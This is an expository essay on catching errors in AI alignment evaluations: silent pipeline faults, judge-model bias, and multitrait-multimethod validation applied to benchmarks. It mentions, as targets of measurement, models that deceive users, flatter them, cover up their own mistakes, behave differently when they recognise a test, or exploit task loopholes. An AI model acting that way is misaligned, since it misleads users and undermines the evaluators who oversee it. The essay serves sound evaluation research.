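# Catching errors in alignment measurement by triangulating independent instruments

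## Where an alignment evaluation can go wrong

An alignment evaluation tests how an AI system tends to behave, rather than what it can do. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers use these tests to estimate how often a language model deceives its users, flatters them, resists shutdown or helps with harmful requests. The result is usually a number, such as the share of conversations in which the model lied. That number depends on a long series of prompts, software and statistics, and a fault anywhere in the series often produces a number that looks normal. Evaluators can look for such faults by measuring the same property again with methods that fail in different ways, which social scientists call triangulation.

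A construct is the property an evaluator wants to measure, such as honesty or willingness to deceive. Nobody can observe a construct directly. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that alignment evaluations infer such properties from finite records of interaction, using instruments that may add their own noise or bias. Here, the instrument means everything that turns a model's behaviour into a score: the scenario, the software around the model, the log, the grader and the statistics. All of these count as part of the instrument because changing any one of them can change the score while the model stays the same.

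### One score, stage by stage

Petri, an open-source testing tool, is a typical instrument. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built it to automate work researchers had done by hand: constructing a simulated environment, running the model in it, reading the transcripts and aggregating the results. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the version that Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents, a researcher writes a short instruction, and an "auditor" model uses it to invent a user and a setting, then converses with the model under test for up to 30 turns. A language model acting as a judge then rates the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy.

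Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an office agent, a model that acts through software tools, lies to its user about a mistake in its work. The evaluator must first define what counts as a lie, including whether leaving the mistake out of a report is one. If the definition is loose, two graders can apply it faithfully and measure different things. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions, for targets such as "harmlessness".

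The next possible source of error is the scenario, which consists of a fictional company, a task, and a file that shows the agent its earlier work was wrong. If the file is missing from the simulated folder, the agent has nothing to conceal, and its silence looks like honesty. The scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, prompts and a loop in which to act, can also cause errors. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list cases in which instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the system prompt conflicted. A scaffold that limits reports to one sentence could keep a model from admitting a mistake it would otherwise have admitted.

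A model run can go wrong even when the evaluator has written everything correctly. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of public AI-testing bodies, warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, for example because of numerical compression or a misconfigured message template. It also warns that aggregate results alone may not reveal the problem.

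The log records what the agent wrote and did, and it is unreliable if it attributes actions to the wrong source. Liu (2026) found in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that the grader on one public leaderboard had written its own reference actions into the agents' records. A parser then extracts the text to be graded from the log. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for the evaluation software Inspect, the built-in extraction scorers mark a response as incorrect when they do not find the expected answer pattern. This is fair if the task asked for that format, but if the evaluator wrote the pattern badly, correct answers are marked wrong.

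The grader may be a fixed rule or a judge model. Some features of a text raise a judge model's grade when they should not. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) cites evidence that judge models give higher scores to longer and more polished answers, even when those answers contain factual errors. In the office scenario, a fluent cover story might get a better honesty grade than a blunt confession.

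An evaluation's aggregate score depends on which samples are counted as well as how they are graded. UK AISI gives an example with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one crash during scoring and one grader verdict that the software cannot read. Inspect leaves out the last two samples and reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the crash had happened earlier, while the model was still working, and the evaluator had chosen to score unfinished work, that sample could have counted as a failure, making the accuracy 1/3. Both conventions are defensible, but readers need to know which one applies to interpret the figure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* likewise warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may rest on implicit assumptions.

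An evaluation can also go wrong at the last step, when the published claim goes further than the evidence supports. Anthropic, for instance, described its Mythos 5.1 model as "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior compared to Opus 5", and tied the statement to its automated audit. The audit alone would not support a claim that the model misbehaves more often in ordinary use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that people routinely draw conclusions about deployed systems from scores on fixed inputs without enough evidence.

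### Faults of the pipeline, the task and the test situation

These faults make a score wrong in different senses. A pipeline error, such as a missing file, a corrupted log or a broken parser, is a fault in the instrument that makes the score wrong even under the evaluation's own rules. Some pipeline errors stop the program or produce an absurd value, so someone notices and fixes them. A silent error is a pipeline error that raises no alarm and yields a number in the expected range. Gilda and Gilda describe one from their own evaluation software, where a mismatch between two components made the system record every script failure as a success. Unit tests, integration tests and inspection of the output all missed it.

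An evaluation can also apply its scoring rules correctly and still fail to measure the intended construct. Anthropic placed models in fictional organisations, planted evidence of wrongdoing in the organisations' files and counted how often the models tried to report it. Some models tried to report even "wrongdoing" that was harmless by design, such as putting sugar in candy. The researchers suggested that the models may have been following narrative patterns more than any coherent drive to minimise harm. An accurate count of reports could therefore be a poor measure of concern about harm. NIST describes a related problem in capability tests: when a model exploits a loophole in a task, the evaluation may not be "measuring what we think it is".

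Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, can also change the behaviour itself. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found such a reaction to a single added sentence across a panel of 20 models.

Where an error occurs affects how it can be fixed. An evaluator who finds a grading bug can often rescore the saved transcripts. Regrading can't fix a poor task. It also can't help if the model behaved differently because of the test, since the transcripts then accurately record behaviour that the evaluator didn't mean to measure.

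### Random and systematic error

Statisticians draw a second distinction that cuts across this one. Write the score from an evaluation as

score = T + B + E,

where T is the value that a faultless measurement would give, B is systematic error and E is random error. E changes from run to run and averages out to zero. B pushes every run in the same direction. An evaluator who averages over *n* independent episodes shrinks the typical size of E in proportion to 1/√*n*, and leaves B where it was.

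Measurements of language models contain a lot of random error that averaging can reduce. The models' answers vary between attempts, and NAAIMES notes that some variation persists even at "temperature zero", the setting that removes deliberate randomness from word choice. For a rate *p* measured over *n* independent episodes, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a judge flags 4% of 1,000 episodes, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8% to 5.2%. With 100,000 episodes and the same rate, it would run from 3.9% to 4.1%. The calculation assumes that every flag, and every missing flag, is correct. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and these methods protect only against the random error E.

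A case from robotics shows the other kind of error. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, kept a simulated robot motionless and found that a safety benchmark's released scoring code recorded a class of stationary objects as having fallen in all 1,950 trials, a result that repeating the trials would not have changed.

A measurement is reliable if the same instrument, applied again to the same thing, gives nearly the same result. Its validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a statement about the construct. Random error reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity and can leave reliability unchanged because it affects every run in the same way. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that reliability is easy to achieve with a language model because researchers can sample it as often as they like, whereas psychologists and economists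 cannot ask one person the same question a thousand times and expect fresh answers. Evaluators can therefore easily produce very stable scores, but this stability is not evidence that the scores are correct.

### Two hundred episodes without a grade

Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 episodes with the office agent. The judge model starts grading only when the agent sends a closing signal. In 200 episodes the agent stops without sending one, so the judge never runs and the software stores the default value, zero, which means "clean" in the results file. The judge grades the other 800 episodes and flags 40 for deception.

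The published rate is 40/1,000, or 4%, and the rate among graded episodes is 40/800, or 5%. The rate for all 1,000 episodes depends on how the judge would have graded the missing 200. If it would have flagged none of them, the rate is the published 4%, which is the lowest the records allow. If it would have flagged all of them, the rate is 240/1,000, or 24%. In general, if *g* of *N* episodes reach the grader and *f* receive a flag, the full count is between *f* and *f* + (*N* − *g*). The range of possible rates is as wide as the ungraded share, here 20 percentage points, and running ten times as many episodes does not narrow it if the same fraction is lost.

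The 5% figure assumes that the missing episodes resemble the rest, and whether they do depends on why they are missing. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the graders never scored 51 submissions that were too long for them to take in, and long submissions may differ from short ones. An agent that is covering up a mistake may also end its conversations in an unusual way. If half of the missing episodes were deceptive, the rate would be 14%, more than three times the published rate.

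This example is invented, but Liu found the same problem on a leaderboard where the grader had processed only 51% of one agent's episodes and the rest were recorded as failures. The missing grades made the agent look worse than it was, which gives its developers a reason to complain. In an alignment evaluation where zero means "no misbehaviour", recording ungraded episodes as zero makes the model look better, and people have less reason to investigate a reassuring result.

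Now compare the faulty evaluation with a sound one.

| | Every episode graded | 200 episodes ungraded |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes run | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Published rate | 4% | 4% |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.8% to 5.2% | 2.8% to 5.2% |
| Episodes graded | 1,000 | 800 |
| Flag rates the records allow | 4% | 4% to 24% |

A careful publication would print the first four rows, but they are identical for the two evaluations, so even an expert reader could not use them to tell the evaluations apart. The fifth row would reveal the fault, but evaluators seldom print it. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular repositories of training and evaluation code and found none that reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. In 31 of the entries it scored, the code dropped failures without any visible counter,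 and in 11 it included them in the score.

Evaluation software that counts unscored samples can still miss some. If Inspect runs a sample twice and gets one correct grade and one unreadable verdict, by default it averages them to a correct answer and, as UK AISI documents, counts no unscored samples. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) audited 76 places where its evaluation code, some of it borrowed, handled errors. Most were harmless or raised an alarm, but 24 were silent. The audit traced eight effects that could hide a failed run or misstate how it had ended, though the design already guarded against five of them.

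Liu proposes that every leaderboard print the fraction of episodes that reached the grader, and in this example that number would be enough to reveal the fault. But it checks for a fault that somebody has already found. The next one may be in the parser or the scenario files, where the graded fraction would still be 100%. Gilda and Gilda found their reversed verdicts only through a forensic analysis of the database, and nobody who saw a score of 4% would have a reason to begin one. What could reveal a fault that nobody suspects?

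## Convergent and discriminant validity: the multitrait-multimethod matrix

An evaluator who measures the same property in two different ways can detect an error without knowing what to look for. If a questionnaire and a set of graded transcripts rank a group of models in opposite orders on deception, at least one of them does not measure what the evaluator intended. Psychologists worked out much of the logic of such comparisons in the 1950s for tests of intelligence and personality.

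Psychologists had no correct answers to check their tests against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered qualities such as anxiety, for which no existing measure, not even a psychiatrist's rating, can be treated as the true one. They proposed judging a test by its whole pattern of correlations with other measurements. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across the subjects, who were people in their case and are models in an AI evaluation.

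In their illustration, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test could be measuring either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. A correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness favours anxiety. Correlations close to zero with social class, vocational aims and values make it fairly safe to reject ambition.

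*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned this reasoning into a procedure. It requires evidence that different methods of measuring the same construct agree (convergent validity) and that measures of different constructs do not agree more than they should (discriminant validity).

Agreement between two tests is not enough to show that they measure the trait they are named for, because they can agree for other reasons. The classic example is a test of "social intelligence". Its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of ordinary mental ability that used a different type of task. The positive correlations among the social subtests were therefore no evidence of a separate social ability.

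Scores also depend on how the tester obtained them. Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines a construct (they wrote "trait") with a procedure that testers could also use to measure other constructs. The part of a score that comes from the procedure is a method effect. Psychologists had known of such effects since at least 1920, when a study found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which was implausibly high for the qualities themselves. Similarly, a judge model that rewards polished prose could make grades for honesty and helpfulness correlate more strongly than the qualities do.

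A high correlation between two questionnaires may mean that the traits they measure are related or that the questionnaires share a method. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator needs at least two traits and two methods, and must measure every trait with every method.

### The blocks of the matrix

The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations between scores for several traits, each measured by several methods. Campbell and Fiske illustrated it with invented figures for three traits and three methods, which give nine scores per person and 36 correlations between different scores. The diagonal contains the reliabilities of the nine scores. Each entry belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the two scores share a trait, a method, both or neither.

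| The two scores share | Original term | Example from the invented matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | monotrait-monomethod, or reliability | 0.89 |
| Trait only | monotrait-heteromethod, or validity | 0.57 |
| Method only | heterotrait-monomethod | 0.51 |
| Neither | heterotrait-heteromethod | 0.22 |

Reliability in the matrix is the correlation between a score and its repeat. Trochim points out in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that reliabilities should be the highest values in the table, because a measurement should agree with itself more than with anything else. Campbell and Fiske saw reliability and validity as regions of one continuum, which runs from agreement between measurements that are as similar as possible (reliability) to agreement between measurements that are as different as possible (validity). Rerunning an evaluation with a new random seed belongs near the reliability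 end. Giving the same transcripts to a different judge model is a little closer to the validity end, but still a long way from using a new method.

The correlations of 0.51 and 0.22 are between the same two traits, but the scores behind the 0.51 also share a method. If all the tests are about equally reliable, the difference between the two correlations indicates the size of the method effect.

### The four criteria

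Campbell and Fiske gave their criteria in this order:

1. Correlations between scores that share only a trait should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to encourage further work.
2. Each of these correlations should exceed those that its two scores have, within the same pair of methods, with scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each should also exceed the correlations that its two scores have with other traits under the same method.
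4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another in every block, even if the general level differs.

The requirement that correlations differ from zero concerns convergence, and the other three concern discrimination. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed even the seemingly easy comparison with correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method. The comparison between trait and method is harder. Even in their invented matrix, the correlation of 0.57 for one trait across two methods exceeds the 0.51 between different traits under the first method but is below the 0.68 under the second.

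Real matrices were worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated at 0.74, but the honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with honesty scores from a word-association test. The ratings alone would have seemed to give a consistent picture of the children's characters. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst scores from an activity wheel correlated at 0.87. That is about as high as the scores' own reliabilities, 0.83 and 0.92, so the wheel barely distinguished hunger from thirst.

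Campbell and Fiske then looked for data more favourable to their discipline and chose ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists. On the traits with the best record, the correlations between self-ratings and teammates' ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.46. They thought this was typical of the best results from personality ratings. They declined to reduce the matrix to a single statistic because they wanted testers to use the full matrix to decide which methods to replace and which concepts to define more precisely.

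### Sycophancy and deception by two methods

Suppose an evaluator measures sycophancy and deception in many models. Each model answers a questionnaire on both traits, and a judge model grades transcripts of its conversations for both. Let the trait explain 40% of the variance in every score (its spread across models), the method another 40% and noise the remaining 20%. If every component has a mean of zero and a variance of one, then

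score = √0.4 · T + √0.4 · M + √0.2 · E,

where T is the model's level of the trait, M is its reaction to the method and E is noise. M differs from model to model. One model may describe itself favourably on any questionnaire, whatever the subject, and another may write in a style that the judge dislikes. Let the two traits correlate at 0.5, and let the effects of the two methods be unrelated to each other and to the traits.

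The correlation between two scores is then the sum of what their trait parts and their method parts contribute:

- same trait, different methods: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4
- different traits, same method: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6
- different traits, different methods: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2

A repeat of one measurement shares the trait and the method but has fresh noise, so the reliability is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

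| | Sycophancy, questionnaire | Deception, questionnaire | Sycophancy, transcripts | Deception, transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, questionnaire | (0.8) | | | |
| Deception, questionnaire | 0.6 | (0.8) | | |
| Sycophancy, transcripts | 0.4 | 0.2 | (0.8) | |
| Deception, transcripts | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | (0.8) |

The scores converge, since the correlation of 0.4 between different methods measuring the same trait is well above zero. It also exceeds the 0.2 between scores that share neither trait nor method. The scores fail the comparison between trait and method, because 0.4 is less than the 0.6 between different traits measured by the same method. A model's sycophancy score on the questionnaire predicts its deception score on the questionnaire better than it predicts its sycophancy score from transcripts. The criterion about patterns does not apply, because with two traits each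 triangle of the table contains only one correlation.

The same arithmetic gives the largest method effect the evaluator can tolerate. Let *t* be the trait's share of the variance, *m* the method's share and ρ the correlation between the traits. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method when *t* > ρ*t* + *m*, or *m* < *t*(1 − ρ). With these figures, the method would have to explain less than 20% of the variance. This limit shrinks as the correlation between the traits rises, so the test can fail because the traits were poorly chosen as well as because the method is poor.

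An evaluator with only the questionnaire would see the 0.6 and might report that sycophantic models are strongly inclined to deceive, even though two thirds of that figure comes from the questionnaire itself.

### A reversed scale and a uniform error

If 5 on the questionnaire means "always flatters the user" but a pipeline error makes the scoring code treat it as "never", the most sycophantic models receive the lowest sycophancy scores. Every correlation involving this score then changes sign.

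| | Sycophancy, questionnaire | Deception, questionnaire | Sycophancy, transcripts | Deception, transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, questionnaire | (0.8) | | | |
| Deception, questionnaire | −0.6 | (0.8) | | |
| Sycophancy, transcripts | −0.4 | 0.2 | (0.8) | |
| Deception, transcripts | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | (0.8) |

The reliability is still 0.8, because a repeat of the questionnaire would go through the same faulty code. The evaluator can locate the fault from the other entries, since all three negative correlations involve the questionnaire's sycophancy score and the correlations among the remaining scores haven't changed. With only the two sycophancy scores, the evaluator would have seen a correlation of −0.4 but couldn't have told which score to distrust. Cronbach and Meehl had already pointed out that when any two tests don't correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either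 test or in the idea of the construct.

The signs do not prove that this score is faulty, because reversing the other three scores would produce the same table. The evaluator blames this score because one error is more likely than three. If a shared parser reversed both questionnaire scores, all four correlations between the methods would turn negative, and the evaluator could not tell from the table which method was at fault.

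Some negative correlations are legitimate. For example, staff ratings of the trainee psychologists' cheerfulness and seriousness correlated at −0.14, and Campbell and Fiske printed a personality inventory with one variable inverted to reduce the number of negative entries. A negative correlation between two measures of the same trait is much harder to justify.

A different fault leaves no trace in the matrix. Suppose a badly worded instruction leads the judge to add the same amount to every model's deception score. Four models that deceive in 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of conversations come out at 22%, 24%, 26% and 28%. A correlation depends only on each model's distance from the average, and the average has risen by the same 20 points. In symbols, for any constant *c*,

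cov(X + *c*, Y) = cov(X, Y),

and the variance of X does not change either. Every entry in the matrix stays the same, although the average rate of deception has gone from 5% to 25%.

Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the correlations either. If the software recorded a random fifth of every model's episodes as clean without grading them, as in the earlier example, each published rate would be about four fifths of what it should be, but the correlations would be unaffected apart from a little extra noise.

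In the earlier equation, score = T + B + E, the matrix can therefore reveal only the part of the systematic error B that differs between models. This seriously limits its use in alignment evaluation, where evaluators often need to know how frequently a model misbehaves, not only how it ranks. To find a uniform error, they have to check the level of the scores, for example with control cases (inputs whose correct score is known). An error goes undetected in the matrix only if it is the same for every model. If the judge's scale stops at 10 and some models already score 9, the added points change the distances between models, and so the correlations.

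### Correcting for noise

Noise lowers every correlation between different scores. The standard correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

In the worked matrix every reliability is 0.8, so correcting for unreliability raises the entries of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. Their order doesn't change, so measures of different traits by the same method still correlate more strongly than measures of the same trait by different methods.

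The correction matters more when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the evaluator scores only a few transcripts per model, and the reliability of the transcript scores drops from 0.8 to 0.4. The correlation between the two sycophancy scores falls from 0.4 to 0.28, and the correlations between scores with nothing in common fall from 0.2 to 0.14. The two questionnaire scores still correlate at 0.6, so the gap that measures the questionnaire's method effect grows from 0.40 to 0.46, although nothing about the questionnaire has changed. Campbell and Fiske warned that an unreliable test can exaggerate the apparent method effect in another test. Correcting the sycophancy correlation for the lower reliability, by dividing 0.28 by √(0.8 × 0.4), gives 0.5 again.

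Noise was not the main problem with the schoolchildren's honesty scores. The reliabilities were 0.80 for the ratings and 0.38 for the word-association test. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between these two measures of honesty from 0.12 to only about 0.22, and it raises the correlation between ratings of honesty and ratings of courtesy from 0.74 to about 0.91.

What counts as noise depends on what the evaluator repeats. If the evaluator sends the same transcripts to the judge twice, the reliability estimate leaves out variation in the model's own behaviour, and the correction will be too small. The judge's steady preferences do not count as noise and make the score look more reliable.

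### Factor models and why they fail

Campbell and Fiske compared the entries by eye. To estimate how much trait and method contribute to each score, many later researchers used confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies which hidden quantities, or factors, affect which scores, and a program searches for the strengths of these effects and the correlations between factors that best reproduce the observed table. In the most general version, every score depends on one trait factor and one method factor. Traits may correlate with other traits, and methods with other methods.

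The matrix may not determine the answer. The worked example came from traits and methods that each explained 40% of the variance, with related traits and unrelated methods, but a very different set of assumptions produces the same matrix.

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the trait | 40% | 20% |
| Variance from the method | 40% | 60% |
| Correlation between the traits | 0.5 | 0 |
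| Correlation between the methods | 0 | 1/3 |
| Same trait, different methods | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.4 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.6 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.2 | 0 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 |

In the second account, sycophancy and deception are unrelated, and half of the apparent convergence comes from an error that the two methods share. The model is unidentified, meaning that both accounts imply the same correlations and no amount of data could distinguish them.

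A larger matrix helps, though not reliably. Brannick and Spector (1990) explain in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that the general model needs at least three traits and three methods, or two of one and four of the other, to have more correlations than unknowns. Even then, the solution may not be unique. Three traits and three methods are still too few if all the strengths are equal, as in the worked example.

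Brannick and Spector fitted the model to 18 published matrices and had problems with 17. For 12 of these, the program did not converge, meaning it failed to settle on a stable answer. All 17 solutions were inadmissible, mostly because they contained impossible values, such as negative variances or correlations above 1. Small samples do not seem to explain this, since only one of the eight matrices with more than 200 subjects gave a usable result. In simulations, they found that a trivial mistake in specifying a single value could stop the program from converging.

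Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, ran a larger test on 435 matrices, some from a survey of American schoolboys and some from simulated data. The general model gave proper solutions for 23% of them and did worst with small matrices and small samples. The correlated-uniqueness model, which has no method factors, gave proper solutions for 98%. It lets the parts of scores that the traits don't explain correlate freely among scores from the same method.

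The drawback of the alternative model is that it assumes different methods have unrelated effects. When Marsh and Bailey simulated methods with related effects, the model attributed some of the shared error to the traits and so overstated convergence. The bias was small in their simulations, but it is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know whether two instruments agree because they share an error.

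Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, return to comparing the blocks, but with better correlations in them. They fit one factor to several questions for each combination of trait and method. This ordinary measurement model rarely fails to converge, and it removes noise before the entries are compared. They then test each of the original criteria statistically, with standard errors. They also treat the methods as potentially interesting in their own right, since a method that is a nuisance to one researcher may be what another wants to study.

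Their demonstration used data on 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, with five traits, such as self-concept and achievement, measured across five school subjects. School subject took the place of method. The average correlation was 0.43 for the same trait in different subjects, 0.39 for different traits in the same subject, and 0.15 for different traits in different subjects. The same-trait average was thus only 0.04 higher than the same-subject average. Achievement was an exception, with scores in different subjects correlating at about 0.7 to 0.8, so those tests hardly distinguished one subject from another. Since school subjects are real content, the demonstration provides little evidence of how well the framework works when an instrument is biased.

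Marsh and colleagues also divide the variance by subtraction, and their formulas work on the small matrix of sycophancy and deception. The part specific to the method is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the part specific to each trait is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Another 0.2 is common to all four scores, and the remaining 0.2 is noise. These figures are the same under both accounts in the table above, which differ only over what the common part is. Campbell and Fiske had faced the same question with a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge. One analyst attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, which might have been real competence or the multiple-choice format that all the items shared.

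The newer framework does not help with uniform error. One of its five guidelines is "mean consistency", but this refers to average correlations, not average scores. Marsh and colleagues mention earlier proposals to compare mean levels across methods, but this requires a common unit, which a five-point questionnaire and a percentage of deceptive conversations do not have.

### What the method requires

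The design must be crossed, so that every method covers every trait in the same subjects. In Campbell and Fiske's example of an uncrossed design, a theory predicts that trait A goes with trait B and not with trait C, and the researcher measures A and B by questionnaire but C by observing behaviour. The prediction may then hold only because A and B were both measured by questionnaire. A full crossing is often laborious and sometimes absurd, and Trochim asks whether anyone would measure weight by "observation". Trochim says the matrix has been little used since 1959 and blames the difficulty of full crossing, although Marsh and Bailey call the matrix perhaps the most frequently used design for validating constructs.

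The methods must also really differ. Campbell and Fiske recommend varying the stimuli, the setting, the observers and the scoring procedure. In the study of trainee psychologists, the staff had seen the self-ratings and the teammates' ratings before making their own, so Campbell and Fiske relied mainly on the comparison between trainees and teammates. The methods would also not be independent if one judge model graded both the transcripts and free-text answers to the questionnaire. If the two method effects in the worked example correlated at 0.5, the correlation between the sycophancy scores would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 even though neither instrument had improved.

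Including traits that should be unrelated can expose a shared error of this kind. Campbell and Fiske advise including at least two traits that should be independent of each other. Suppose the evaluator adds a trait that should be unrelated to sycophancy, and that trait and method have the same strengths as before. The correlation between the new trait measured by questionnaire and sycophancy measured from transcripts would be zero under the first account of the worked matrix, but 0.2 under the second, because there the methods share an error. The test is only as good as the evaluator's reasons for believing that the traits are unrelated. No matrix can show that a trait is distinct from traits the evaluator left out.

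Finally, the method needs many subjects that vary in the traits being measured. If nearly all the models in a sample refuse to deceive, their deception scores hardly differ, and the correlations shrink towards zero even if both instruments work well. Marsh and colleagues suggest more than 200 subjects as a conservative minimum for their framework. With 200 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.51. With 20 models, the size of the panel in Chupilkin's study, the interval for the same correlation is about −0.05 to 0.72. A true correlation of 0.2 would appear negative in about one in five samples of 20, which is often enough to obscure the pattern of signs that exposed the reversed scale. Several versions of one developer's model are also likely to resemble each other, so a panel of 20 may contain fewer than 20 independent subjects.

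## What the matrix shows when applied to AI benchmarks

Developers of AI benchmarks often don't check their tests against other tests of the same property. Bean and colleagues reviewed the papers behind 445 benchmarks and found that about 35% made such a comparison and 53% offered some evidence of validity. These figures are rough, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covered only papers from leading academic conferences, so it may have missed tests that AI companies publish themselves.

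Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks with the same stated purpose rank the models in the same order. They could not fill in Campbell and Fiske's matrix because benchmark developers have not measured every concept by every method. Instead, they sorted the benchmarks into 11 concepts: four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven related to safety (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias).

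For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares how the two rank the models and ignores the distances between scores. They then averaged the correlations between benchmarks of the same concept, and those between benchmarks of different concepts. No benchmark was a validated reference, so they compared each one with a whole group of benchmarks.

### A fault in the researchers' own pipeline

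Desai and colleagues first checked their results against the published results of HELM, an older benchmark study. The two projects shared 14 benchmarks and three models. HELM shows a model some solved examples before each question, while Desai and colleagues showed none and told the model in words how to format its answer. They expected the scores to differ but the order of the three models to stay the same. The order changed on four benchmarks with free-text answers, where the mean correlation with HELM was 0.25, compared with 0.74 on the other ten.

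The gap between those two averages is partly a result of selection, because the researchers singled out the four benchmarks for disagreeing with HELM. The comparison also covers only three models, so without ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The other ten benchmarks did not fully agree with HELM. Desai and colleagues report that the four free-text benchmarks they kept reproduced HELM's order, so the six multiple-choice ones must have averaged only about 0.6.

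The models' answers are better evidence of a fault. On Dyck, one of the four benchmarks, Llama-2-70B gave no answer that the software could score. On bAbI, the instructions specified a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions got these questions wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. The researchers compared rankings to choose which benchmarks to inspect, but that comparison could hardly have exposed this silent error by itself, because almost every model got the same questions wrong.

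The researchers dropped these four benchmarks and another four on which the best model barely beat the median one, leaving 48. However, 13 of the 14 benchmarks shared with HELM test capabilities, so the safety benchmarks had almost no outside check of this kind.

### Capability tests agree too widely, safety tests too little

The main results appear below for all the models and for two halves, split by whether the model came out before October 2024.

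| Average rank correlation, or difference between two averages | All 53 models | 27 older models | 26 newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within capability concepts, minus within safety concepts | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Within capability concepts, minus between them (without summarisation) | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour: with capability tests, minus with other safety concepts (signs ignored) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
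| Refusal with over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |

Capability benchmarks converge, but only those for summarisation discriminate. The model rankings from two reasoning tests are no more similar than those from a reasoning test and a knowledge test. Safety benchmarks often fail to converge. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs correlate at around zero or below. Several safety concepts are also slightly closer to capability than to other safety concepts, though the difference of 0.04 is too small to be strong evidence.

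Two benchmarks can produce similar rankings even if the models succeed on different kinds of question, so Desai and colleagues also examined single answers. They used a standard formula from educational testing,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the model's level on a trait and *b* is the difficulty of the question. For each pair of benchmarks they fitted the formula twice, once with a single θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They then tested both versions on a fifth of the answers, which they had held back. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a version rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

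Giving two benchmarks separate traits improved the AUC by an average of 0.012 when both were meant to measure the same capability concept, and by 0.032 when both were meant to measure the same safety concept. The gain was 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The item-level results therefore mostly support the rankings. The published confidence intervals are very narrow (0.0319 to 0.0326 for the safety figure), but the researchers calculated them by resampling questions, so the intervals don't show how the result would change with other models.

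The two analyses sometimes conflict. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, correlate at 0.57, yet modeling separate traits improves the predictions for this pair by 0.063, far more than usual. Desai and colleagues flag such pairs and treat neither analysis as decisive.

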